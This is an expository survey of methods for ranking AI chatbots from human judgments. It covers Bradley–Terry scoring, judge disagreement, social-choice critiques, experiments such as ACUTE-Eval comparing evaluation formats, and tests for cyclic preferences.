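Suppose half the judges rank three systems A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three systems the same score. The result would be the same if the judges had no preference and chose at random. The difference matters to a company choosing a system for its staff. If the staff have no preference, any system will do, but if they are divided like these judges, A and C are each the first choice of half the staff and the last choice of the other half.

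If each judge makes one forced choice, collecting more choices does not reveal this distinction. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the general point that a better statistical method cannot recover it from anonymous forced choices, because the data do not contain it. Single choices also hide how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an evaluator who cares about the worse-off would choose the first.

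Asking the same judge a second question can reveal the split. Suppose each judge compares A with B and then B with C. In the divided group, everyone who chose A over B also chooses B over C, while in the indifferent group only about half do. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a more general result for people whose preferences depend on known features of the options, which each person weights differently. One comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average benefit, but not to measure how much people differ. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people also say how strong their preference is, are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

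A tie option helps too, since indifferent judges can use it. But a judge may also declare a tie because each system is better in a different way, so *What Does Disagreement Mean?* warns against reading every tie as a sign that the options can't be compared. Evaluators can learn more from existing data by keeping an anonymous label for each judge and looking at that judge's choices together.

### Fixed weights or an overall question

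Researchers who collect judgments on several attributes can combine them with fixed weights, for example by fitting a Bradley–Terry score for each attribute and taking a weighted average. This always produces a ranking. If they also publish the separate scores, readers can apply other weights. A hospital might give trust more weight than a novelist would.

Scores for different attributes are hard to combine because they do not share a natural unit. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B on trust but only 30% on clarity. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A leads by 0.41 on trust and trails by 0.85 on clarity. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, and A overtakes it only if trust gets more than about 68% of the weight. But the larger gap on clarity may mean only that differences in clarity are easy to see, so most judges agree about them, and it does not show that clarity matters more.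 Equal weights therefore give more influence to attributes on which judges agree.

The alternative is to ask judges for an overall preference and let each one weigh the attributes. The evaluator then doesn't have to choose weights or a common unit, and judges can consider qualities that are not on the list. However, the weights are hidden, may differ from judge to judge, and can change when researchers recruit different people.

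An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can happen when the criteria are hidden. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the judgments say which of two replies was more helpful and the other half say which was more harmless. They trained three statistical models to score replies: one on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments, and one on both sets without labels showing which criterion each judgment used. They then tested each model on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and measured how often it agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

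| Training judgments | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling produced a compromise that nobody had chosen. The researchers then tried a method that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of just one. One version used the low end of the range and reduced the first figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. With labels, a developer could instead decide how to trade one quality against the other.

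Researchers can also ask people to judge each attribute as well as give an overall preference, then estimate how much each attribute counts towards that preference. Conitzer and colleagues propose something similar for training AI systems. People would explain their rankings by saying how well each reply meets a fixed set of principles, and the developer would learn separately how to score each principle and how to combine the scores. The estimated weights are of little use, though, if people can't judge the attributes separately and one general impression colours all their answers.

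### The dispute over single rankings

Critics from social choice theory object to treating disagreement as error. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that treating it this way makes sense when people are trying to estimate the same fact, but not when they have different values. They propose judging a method by whether it meets basic requirements, such as unanimity (Arrow's third condition) and majority consistency. Majority consistency means that if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should return that order.

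They proved that Bradley–Terry can fail both requirements when it calculates scores as a weighted sum of an option's features, as some systems for training chatbots do. Because the same weights must fit all the comparisons, the best overall fit can reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical method that violates them less often than Bradley–Terry. On an ordinary leaderboard, where each system's score can vary independently and the pairs are evenly sampled, Bradley–Terry respects unanimity but can still violate majority consistency. In the example with 55% and 45%, the majorities give the order A, B, C, but the fit gives B, A, C.

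Defenders of single rankings can reply that many decisions require one, such as when a company can buy only one system or a developer must choose which version to release. Conitzer and colleagues themselves accept that building separate AI systems for different groups is not always feasible. Majority cycles may also be rare in practice. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, analyzed votes from LMArena with a method that can represent cycles. The result on the pooled votes was a single system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top, though there could be cycles lower down. Tang and colleagues found that a method able to represent cycles predicted votes no better than Elo, which is also consistent with cycles being rare.

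The choice of method may not always matter much. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) scored a contest between AI agents with Elo and three voting rules. In one phase, all four methods gave the same top three. In another phase, the voting rules agreed on the leading agent, but one rule ranked an agent second that a different rule ranked sixth. These results come from games between agents, so they are little evidence of how often the rules would disagree on human preferences.

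Even if cycles are rare, part of the criticism remains, because the 55/45 and even-split examples contain no cycles. An evaluator who needs a single ranking could also use the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by how many rivals each beats by a majority and puts A first in the 55/45 example. The disagreement is therefore partly about which single ranking to publish.

### Recent proposals and what they give up

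Some researchers would replace the full ranking with a maximal lottery, which assigns each system a probability so that a system drawn at random wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival. In Condorcet's cycle each system has a probability of one third, and a system that beats every rival has a probability of one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposed using these lotteries to train AI systems, and Khalaf and colleagues use them for evaluation. The result identifies a top group but doesn't rank the other systems. The probabilities can also change suddenly. In the 55/45 example the lottery chooses A, but if the share of judges who rank the systems ABC fell from 51% to 49%, it would switch entirely to B.

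Khalaf and colleagues also found that a system can win overall and still do badly with some groups. For the five pairs of systems with the most disagreement on LMArena, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. Their "robust lottery" method selects the mix of systems with the best result in its weakest group. On the LMArena votes, it chose four systems instead of one, which raised the win rate in the weakest groups and lowered it modestly in the strongest. The evaluator has to decide which groups count, and the method can protect only groups that the data identify. For LMArena, the researchers could identify groups only by the language of the prompt.

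*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ranking but changes its purpose. It describes two populations choosing among six systems, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of users rank the systems from *a* (best) to *f* (worst), and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten groups of equal size have more varied tastes. Each pair of systems has the same win rate in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them from *a* to *f* in both. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three systems that 40% of users rank lowest.

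Their proposal aims for a ranking in which, for any *k*, no more than about 1 in *k* users prefer the same system outside the top *k* to every system in it. They tested it on simulated users with preferences modelled on LMArena's rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed this requirement for the top five, except when users' tastes varied widely, while the new methods met it throughout.

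The method needs several comparisons from each user, and the later ones depend on earlier answers, so evaluators can't simply apply it to votes they already have. A high rank also no longer means that most people prefer a system to those below it. In the population split 60% to 40%, a top three that met the requirement could include *f*, even though a majority of users rank it last.

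## Experiments that compare ways of asking

The statistical methods described so far take people's judgments as given, but the judgments depend on how researchers ask for them. To find out how much, researchers have evaluated the same systems in several ways and compared the results. The most detailed of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used chatbots that are now long out of date. Each newer experiment covers only some of the same questions.

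### ACUTE-Eval

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) proposed a method in which a third-party judge sees two whole conversations side by side, each between a person and a different system. The systems' messages are in colour and the people's are in grey, to keep the judge's attention on the systems. The judge answers one question, such as which speaker is more engaging, by choosing one of the two systems, with no option for a tie. Judges are also encouraged to give a short reason.

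The judges are paid online workers, so Li and colleagues built in several checks. Each worker's first comparison has a known answer, because it sets a conversation between two people against one with a weak chatbot. The researchers discard the work of anyone who prefers the chatbot or never gives a reason. They let each worker judge only a few pairs, because limiting each person's influence made results easier to repeat in early trials. They show each pair of conversations only once, so a few unusual conversations can't decide the result. They also compared a system with itself as a check, and the choices split close to 50/50.

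Before the main experiment, Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings of questions about four qualities. They collected about 20 judgments for each wording, using one hand-picked pair of conversations per topic area. In each pair, one conversation was between two people and the other was with a chatbot that kept repeating itself. The table shows agreement (the share of judges who gave the more common answer) for the four questions about interest.

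| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| If one speaker is interesting and the other boring, which is more interesting? (shortened) | 86.7% |
| "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |

Agreement ranged from 82.5% to 87.5% for questions about engagement, from 71.4% to 76.9% for humanness, and from 85% to 100% for knowledge. Questions that named both extremes, like the first in the table, had the highest agreement for interest and knowledge but the lowest for humanness, so no style of wording was best for every quality.

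These figures are rough. With 20 judges, random answers would produce an average agreement of about 59%, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance. The 17-point gap between the best and worst questions about interest is only about 1.3 standard errors. The experiment is a reason for researchers to test their wording, but it is weak evidence that these wordings are the best.

High agreement also does not show that a question measures the quality it names. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree without understanding the question as the researcher intended. In their test pair, the chatbot repeated itself, which people strongly dislike, so a judge could have chosen the human speaker as more engaging, more interesting and more knowledgeable for that reason alone. Twenty judges who did this would agree perfectly on which speaker was more knowledgeable without having considered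 what either speaker knew.

### Choices against ratings

Li and colleagues then used the method on two sets of chatbots. In PersonaChat, the speakers had invented personalities and got to know each other, while in Wizard of Wikipedia they discussed a topic in depth. Earlier studies had published ratings for many pairs of these systems, so the researchers could check how many differences each method detected at the usual 5% significance level.

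| Question | Pairs with ratings | Detected by ratings | Detected by choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Interesting (PersonaChat) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Human (PersonaChat) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Engaging (PersonaChat) | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Pairwise choices detected more differences than ratings in three of the four rows, but fewer in the last. The comparison changes the judges as well as the method, because the ratings came from people who had taken part in the conversations and the choices came from people who had only read them. The two methods usually ranked the same system higher. One exception was on Wizard of Wikipedia, where participants rated human partners 1.2 points more engaging than one of the chatbots, but readers chose that chatbot over the humans 52% of the time.

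The researchers estimated how likely each method was to give a significant result after a given number of hours of work, using one fairly close pair of PersonaChat chatbots. Choices gave a significant result, but ratings did not. This was only one pair, and Smith and colleagues later found that the method that needed the least work depended on which chatbots they compared.

### Letting a system talk to itself

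Collecting conversations with people takes time and money, so Li and colleagues also tried self-chat, in which a system plays both speakers and human judges compare the resulting conversations. Self-chat was cheaper and detected all nine differences in the last row of the table, whereas comparing conversations with people had detected three. Six of the seven PersonaChat chatbots ranked in the same order as before.

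The exception was a chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face. It ranked fourth of the seven when it talked with people, but its conversations with itself quickly degenerated into unnatural text, and it came last. Its win rate against a chatbot called Interesting fell from 45% to 16%. The degeneration was a real fault, but people using the chatbot would not have encountered it in that form. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise interpreting the results carefully.

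A system could gain an unfair advantage by reciting human conversations from its training data. In a check for this, fewer than 1% of the exchanges in the top chatbot's self-chats came directly from that data. The highest figure for any chatbot was about 10%, mostly because that chatbot opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting and answer.

### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared both versions of ACUTE-Eval with three other methods. In turn-by-turn choice, a judge chats and, after each message, picks between two systems' replies. In the two single-rating methods, a judge chats with one system, marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting, then scores the whole conversation on the same qualities from one to five. Every conversation began with "Hi!" and had six messages from each side, and the judge played an assigned character.

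The researchers chose chatbots that were hard to tell apart. They compared BlenderBot3B, a Facebook system with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI system), with three variants. One had learned only from Reddit posts, without fine-tuning, or extra training, on conversations. Another was the same system without a minimum reply length. The third had only 90 million parameters. The table shows how often evaluators preferred BlenderBot3B overall.

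| Method | Against no fine-tuning | Against shorter replies | Against smaller system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn choice | 93% | 74% | 49% |
| Choice between whole conversations | 70% | 77% | 56% |
| Choice between self-chats | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| Single ratings, each reply | 64% | 55% | 59% |
| Single rating at the end | 71% | 58% | 60% |

The largest gap between methods is in the first column. Smith and colleagues suggest that the system without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. Someone taking part in the conversation notices this at once, especially beside a sensible reply, but someone who only reads it may not. The same two methods gave 93% and 54% on the question of which system sounded more human, so a researcher would have reported a huge difference with the first method and almost none with the second.

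Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot3B won more turns than its rival, leaving out the first turn. Counting every turn separately gives 80%. Taking the majority within each conversation exaggerates a consistent advantage. BlenderBot3B won 82% of turns after the first, and a system with an independent 82% chance of winning each of five turns would win most of them in about 96% of conversations. Even when turns are counted separately, a ten-point gap remains between choosing turn by turn and choosing between whole conversations.

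Two features of the design could explain the rest. Turn-by-turn judges took part in the conversation and answered during it, while the judges of whole conversations did neither. The experiment can't separate the effects of timing and taking part. That would require a group of judges who held both conversations themselves and answered only at the end.

In the second column, the three side-by-side methods gave 74% to 82% and the single ratings gave 55% to 58%. Smith and colleagues think judges notice length much more when they can see both systems' replies, and most of all when they see two whole conversations. The judges' written reasons fit this account. Those who chose the longer replies often used words such as "information" and "detailed", though some judges preferred short replies and praised them as "simple" or "direct".

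The way the researchers calculated win rates from single ratings may also have lowered them. They repeatedly drew one rating of each system at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher. The two ratings often came from different people, so the results were affected by differences in how harshly people rate, which a direct comparison would have cancelled out.

No method showed a large difference between the bigger and smaller systems. The turn-by-turn figures typically come from only a few dozen conversations per comparison, so the spread from 49% to 60% in the last column could easily be due to chance.

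### The first and last turns

BlenderBot3B did worst in the first turn. Against the smaller system, it won only 26% of first turns on overall preference, but about half of later turns. Most first replies were greetings, and BlenderBot3B was much less likely to say "Hi" or "Hello" back. Leaving out the first turn generally raised its win rates. Liu and colleagues also left out first turns because greetings gave the systems little room to differ. This reasoning may not apply to a site where people begin with a real question, because the first answer may then be the most useful evidence.

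Later turns seemed to have more influence on the final rating. Smith and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several factors, and found that ratings of later turns tended to predict the final rating better than ratings of earlier ones. They suggest a recency effect, in which people give extra weight to what they saw last. Psychologists have also found a primacy effect, in which first impressions count more, but recency tends to be stronger when people judge immediately, as they did here.

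Giving extra weight to later turns may be sensible rather than a bias, because repetition and contradiction only appear as a conversation goes on. Readers of two finished conversations may also be less affected by recency because they can scroll back.

A single bad reply may also greatly affect how people rate a whole conversation. *SENSE-7* (2025) analysed 695 conversations in which people rated an AI system's empathy at each turn and again at the end. Conversations with at least one poor turn had final ratings about 0.66 points lower, a larger gap than the 0.35 to 0.47 points between the best-rated version of the system and the others. The poor turn may not have caused the lower final rating, because someone in a bad mood might give low ratings throughout. But if one bad reply can spoil a whole conversation, a system could win most turns and still lose the overall comparison.

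### One question at a time or several together

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the turn-by-turn results were similar whichever question judges answered. BlenderBot3B won 63% of all turns against the version with shorter replies on both preference and humanness, and 68% on interest. Each conversation used only one of these questions. In the single-rating methods, judges saw all three qualities together, and their answers differed more from one quality to another. The table shows how often they marked a reply as having each quality.

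| System | Engaging | Human-like | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot3B | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Shorter replies | 71% | 67% | 35% |
| Smaller system | 65% | 65% | 39% |
| No fine-tuning | 55% | 56% | 39% |

The first two systems were nearly equal on engagement, but BlenderBot3B was nine points ahead on interest. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the questions together helped judges distinguish between them. It may also have pushed judges to give different answers, since people can assume that a researcher who asks three questions wants three separate opinions. The result does not show which answers were more accurate, and other experiments are needed to test for a halo effect.

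### How large a difference looks

These results matter for rankings because a 93% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 450 Elo points, compared with 147 for a 70% win rate. The same two chatbots could therefore look far apart on one leaderboard and fairly close on another, even if both rank them in the same order.

A method that finds a larger difference between two systems is not necessarily more accurate. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to win every comparison, so they treated higher win rates as a sign of a more sensitive method. This is reasonable when the other system often talks nonsense, but harder to justify when the difference is reply length. Most people use one chatbot at a time, and seeing two conversations on one screen may make them care about length more than they normally would. If so, the lower figures from single ratings could be closer to everyday experience.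 Researchers can try to correct for length statistically, but they still have to decide how much of people's liking for long replies is a genuine preference.

Liu and colleagues tested four chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-2 without assuming that any was better, using turn-by-turn judgments throughout. One pair differed only in the conversations used for fine-tuning. When judges had to pick one reply, one chatbot led 62% to 38%, a gap of 24 points. When judges could mark both replies as acceptable, or neither, the gap was six points, perhaps because judges with only a slight preference accepted both.

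Rating one system at a time even changed which chatbot came first. Judges accepted 94% of the replies from the smallest of the four chatbots and 83% to 87% of those from the others. But in direct comparisons, the smallest lost to a larger version with the same fine-tuning by 39% to 61%. Liu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to careless judges. A judge who accepts every reply from one system might be inattentive or might like them all, and the data would look the same either way. Each system also had only 11 to 13 conversations, so a few such judges could have changed the order.

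Direct comparison has its own source of error, because the order of the replies can affect which one judges choose. Across Liu and colleagues' experiments with two systems, judges selected the first reply on the screen 55% of the time and the second 49% of the time. The figures add up to more than 100% because some formats allowed judges to select both. Randomising the order prevents either system from benefiting overall, but choices based on position still add noise and pull win rates towards 50%.

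In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tested labelling specific behaviours as an alternative to ratings and choices. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns. Other people then rated each conversation, rated each turn, compared pairs of conversations, or marked whether the chatbot showed a specific behaviour in each reply, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. Judges who labelled behaviours were trained and had to pass a test. Finch and colleagues concluded that these labels were better than ratings or comparisons for measuring separate aspects of a chatbot. A count of contradictions also has a natural zero, unlike a score from comparisons. But it does not show how much a contradiction bothers people, so evaluators would still need another way to measure overall preference.

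### Newer experiments

Current systems rarely produce replies as incoherent as those of the chatbot without fine-tuning, so the kind of gap that was so obvious when people chose between replies turn by turn is probably less common now. Differences in length and style remain, and newer experiments show that the evaluation format still affects the result.

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had the same people choose between replies and rate them. The 38 participants worked through part of a simulated negotiation with 23 turns. At each turn they chose between a reply written by a person and one from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned. Afterwards they rated all the replies they had seen on six qualities. In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half chose the AI's reply, but the ratings showed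 no significant overall difference on five of the qualities, including overall quality. The AI's replies were rated higher on the sixth, use of background knowledge.

The AI's ratings fell relative to those of the human replies as the conversation went on, but the choices showed no significant trend. The share of people who chose the AI's reply ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, and only about 19 people judged each turn, so a gradual decline would be hard to see. The finding of no overall difference may not describe the average across the conversation. In a statistical model that includes change over time, that estimate can describe the start of the conversation instead, depending on how the researchers number the turns.

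*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) also found that ratings and rankings of the same replies can conflict, and attributes this to how people were asked. In one example, people who ranked the replies pointed to differences between them, such as the rejected one being "a bit unnatural". In this part of the study, different groups gave the ratings and the rankings, which may explain some of the conflict.

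An experiment on translation offers a cleaner comparison. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three formats. The same three people judged each translation in every format. The table shows how well they agreed about which of two translations was better, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

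| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better translation, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Putting translations side by side helped most when the translators also marked errors, partly because they marked them more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67% if they saw them together. Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement only slightly, though it cost about a third less and ranked the systems similarly. Song and colleagues think it is harder to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities all at once. Agreement in the side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest texts,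 which suggests that whole conversations may be especially difficult to compare.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues collected comparisons of whole conversations with current voice systems. People called a human agent or a system from Google, OpenAI, xAI or Inworld to book or change a flight. Other people compared the calls on how well the agent did the task and how human it sounded. Leaving out ties, a judge agreed with the other judges 84% of the time about the task and 87% about humanness. Always choosing the shorter call would have matched the majority on the task 65% of the time. Smith and colleagues' judges, by contrast, had tended to prefer longer replies. The difference may be that people enjoy detail in a casual chat but want a booking to be quick.

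Züfle and colleagues tested both pairwise comparisons and single ratings only on AI judges, using recorded conversations between strangers who had rated their own conversations. Comparing two conversations gave no clear advantage over scoring each one separately. In the comparisons, two of the four AI judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. The study's human data can't show which format works better, because the human participants were not asked for single ratings.

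Other experiments with AI judges have had conflicting results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that comparisons worked better than scoring one reply at a time on a general list of criteria, and that the choice of format mattered more than the number of AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive, wordy or flattering replies misled AI judges more often when they compared replies than when they scored each one alone, even when they were told to consider only whether a reply followed its instructions. People may not make the same mistakes, but Smith and colleagues' results on reply length suggest that they, too, can give more weight to a conspicuous quality when they see two replies side by side.

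## Searching for cycles in people's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles in people's choices. The chance of winning rises slightly from each gamble to the next, and the prize falls slightly.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
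| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number, but each chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc. A difference of 1/24, about four percentage points, is hard to see on a disc. Tversky therefore expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *e*. But the chance of winning differs by 17 points between *a* and *e*, and people who notice this and choose *e* complete a cycle.

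Of 18 students in a preliminary session, Tversky kept the eight whose choices already leaned towards the predicted pattern. Each of them then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over several sessions, and most produced the predicted cycle. In a second experiment, again with selected participants, the options were college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Small differences in intellectual ability replaced the small differences in the chance of winning. The experiments suggest that some people choose in cycles when the options are designed to bring this out, but they don't show how common such people are.

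Conversations could have the same effect. Suppose chatbot A is the friendliest and least accurate of three, C is the least friendly and most accurate, and B is in between. A judge may overlook small differences in accuracy and choose the friendlier chatbot, preferring A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A because the difference in accuracy is large enough to notice.

### Cycles or changing preferences

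Tversky's participants did not give the same answer every time, so he needed a statistical test to decide whether their majority choices really formed cycles. Iverson and Falmagne corrected his test in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985). Under the corrected test, only one of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that even a real cycle in someone's majority choices need not mean that the person ever had cyclic preferences. The person may have ranked the options consistently on each occasion, but not always in the same order. Majorities across those occasions can then form a cycle, just as majorities across voters can in Condorcet's paradox.

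Their argument can be tested, because anyone who ranks A, B and C on a given occasion must agree with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Over many occasions, the three choice rates must therefore add up to between 100% and 200%. Rates of 60% for each statement form a cycle, but they add up to 180%, so a person whose ranking changes could produce them. Rates of 70% add up to 210%, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that much of the evidence for intransitive choice was consistent with changing but transitive preferences.

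Michael Birnbaum replied in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that choice rates can also hide cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half. This person is never transitive, but all three rates are 50% and pass the test. Birnbaum also doubted that one person's repeated choices are independent, as the test assumes, and wanted researchers to examine the whole pattern of answers in each session. Regenwetter and colleagues defended their simpler analysis. The two sides disagreed more about method than about how common cycles are, since Birnbaum's experiments with similar gambles had found few people who systematically chose in cycles.

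### One cycle in ACUTE-Eval

Studies of conversations have much less data from each person. In the main ACUTE-Eval experiment, judges compared how engaging seven PersonaChat chatbots and human speakers were. The results for all 28 pairs fitted a single ranking, with humans first and a 50% tie between the last two chatbots, and Li and colleagues reported "no rock-paper-scissors effects". If the chatbots and humans had all been equally engaging, the chance of the results fitting a ranking this well would have been about 1 in 6,700, so at least some of the differences are real.

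Their other PersonaChat results, for self-chats and for questions about humanness and interest, have no cycles either. Together the four sets contain 132 triples of speakers. The win rates are less consistent than the order. Judges chose humans over a chatbot called Lost in Conversation 65% of the time, and Lost in Conversation over a chatbot called Interesting 52% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to choose humans over Interesting at least 65% of the time, but they did so only 52% of the time. With so many triples, though, chance could produce a discrepancy of this size.

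The Wizard of Wikipedia results contain one cycle, among humans and two chatbots that select their replies from a stored collection, one with access to Wikipedia articles and one without. On engagement, judges preferred humans to the chatbot with Wikipedia 62% of the time, the chatbot with Wikipedia to the one without 52% of the time, and the one without to humans 52% of the time.

This is very weak evidence of cyclic preferences. When judges compare three speakers, each of the three pairs can go either way, so there are eight possible outcomes. Six of these rank the speakers in order and two are cycles, one in each direction. If the speakers are equally good, all eight outcomes are equally likely and a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Here the preference for humans over the chatbot with Wikipedia was probably real, but the other two results were close to even. Eight of the ten Wizard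 of Wikipedia comparisons on engagement were significant, and these two, with by far the smallest margins, were almost certainly the two that weren't. If both were decided by chance, they would complete the cycle a quarter of the time.

A cycle is only as certain as its narrowest majority. If each pair had 100 judgments, changing three answers would have reduced the plain chatbot's 52% against humans to 49% and removed the cycle. Researchers would need about 1,700 judgments on that pair to show that a 52% majority is more than chance. The same three speakers formed a consistent order when judges decided who was more knowledgeable, with the plain chatbot first and humans last.

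Collecting 1,700 judgments on each close pair would establish a cycle in the pooled votes, but it would leave open the main question of whether individual judges' choices form cycles. Pooled votes can form a cycle even when each judge is consistent, if the judges disagree with one another.

### What a real test would need

A convincing test would have one judge repeatedly compare all three pairs among the same three systems. Using one judge rules out cycles that come from disagreement between people, and repetition shows how often that judge's answers change by chance. Researchers can then check whether the judge produces more cycles than a consistent person who makes occasional mistakes would.

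Suppose the judge's true order is A, B, C, but each answer has a probability *e* of being wrong. The answers form a cycle if only the one about A and C is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)²*e*, or if only that answer is right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*), for a total of *e*(1 − *e*). When the judge sees the same pair twice, the answers differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Random mistakes therefore produce a cycle among three answers half as often as they produce different answers to a repeated pair.

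A judge who gives different answers to 18% of repeated pairs should produce cycles in about 9% of triples by mistake alone. A reliably higher rate would be evidence that mistakes aren't the only cause. People probably make fewer mistakes about A and C, which are furthest apart, so accidental cycles would usually be even rarer. Researchers still couldn't tell from this comparison whether a judge has cyclic preferences or an order that changes between occasions, so they would also need to look at the choice rates and at patterns within each session, as in the dispute over gambles.

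Collecting the data would be slow. Tversky's participants could compare two gambles in seconds, but a judge who compares three systems 20 times per pair must get through 60 pairs of conversations, which takes ten hours at ten minutes per pair. Even then, all three majorities would be statistically significant only if the judge favoured one system over the other at least 15 times out of 20 in each pairing.

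Comparisons of conversations are also harder to repeat. Judges who see the same transcripts again may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Using new conversations avoids this, but then both the systems' performance and the judge's mood vary.

The usual designs rule out such a test, often for good reasons. The limits Li and colleagues set on each worker made their rankings more reliable but left no repeated choices to analyse. On a public voting site with 57 systems, a visitor who votes on three random pairs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of comparing each of three systems with the other two.

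Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) points out that finding no such evidence does not show that choices are transitive, because the study may be too small. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and checks whether the data rule this out. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%, Toyoda's formula requires about 210 comparisons per pair to conclude at the 5% level that the win rates are transitive. The test needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, so it does not yet suit data as uneven as Chatbot Arena's.

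### Cycles in released votes

Daynauth and colleagues counted cycles in the two sets of human votes that they used to compare ranking methods. They looked only for cycles of three systems. This is enough to show whether any cycles exist because, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

| | Chatbot Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
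| Systems | 57 | 11 |
| Average comparisons per pair | 153 | 52 |
| Possible triples | 29,260 | 165 |
| Cycles found | 393 (1.3%) | 19 (11.5%) |
| Cycles expected from random choices | 7,315 | 41 |

Both sets have far fewer cycles than random choices would produce. For Chatbot Arena the percentage may be too low, because the votes are spread very unevenly across pairs and a triple can't form a cycle if one of its pairs has no votes.

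Daynauth and colleagues used a test that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, and concluded that the inconsistencies were not due to poor judging. But the test compares the number of cycles with what random choices would produce, and people unsurprisingly produce fewer than that. A stricter test would compare the number of cycles with what a transitive order plus noise would produce. If three systems have true win rates of 55%, 55% and 60%, as in the example above, their majorities will form a cycle about one time in ten with 51 comparisons per pair, and about one time in 25 with 101. Noise could therefore account for many of the cycles in SLAM, and perhaps all of them if enough of the systems are close in quality.

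Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, allowed for noise, but they tested whether Chatbot Arena votes fit the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, not whether the votes contain cycles. They started with the five systems that appeared most often and added others up to 21, repeatedly splitting the votes at random into one part for fitting and one for testing. With few systems, only about 10% of the splits departed significantly from the models, compared with about 60% with 21 systems. For each pair of systems, they counted votes separately depending on which answer was shown first, so part of the misfit may come from a preference for the first answer.

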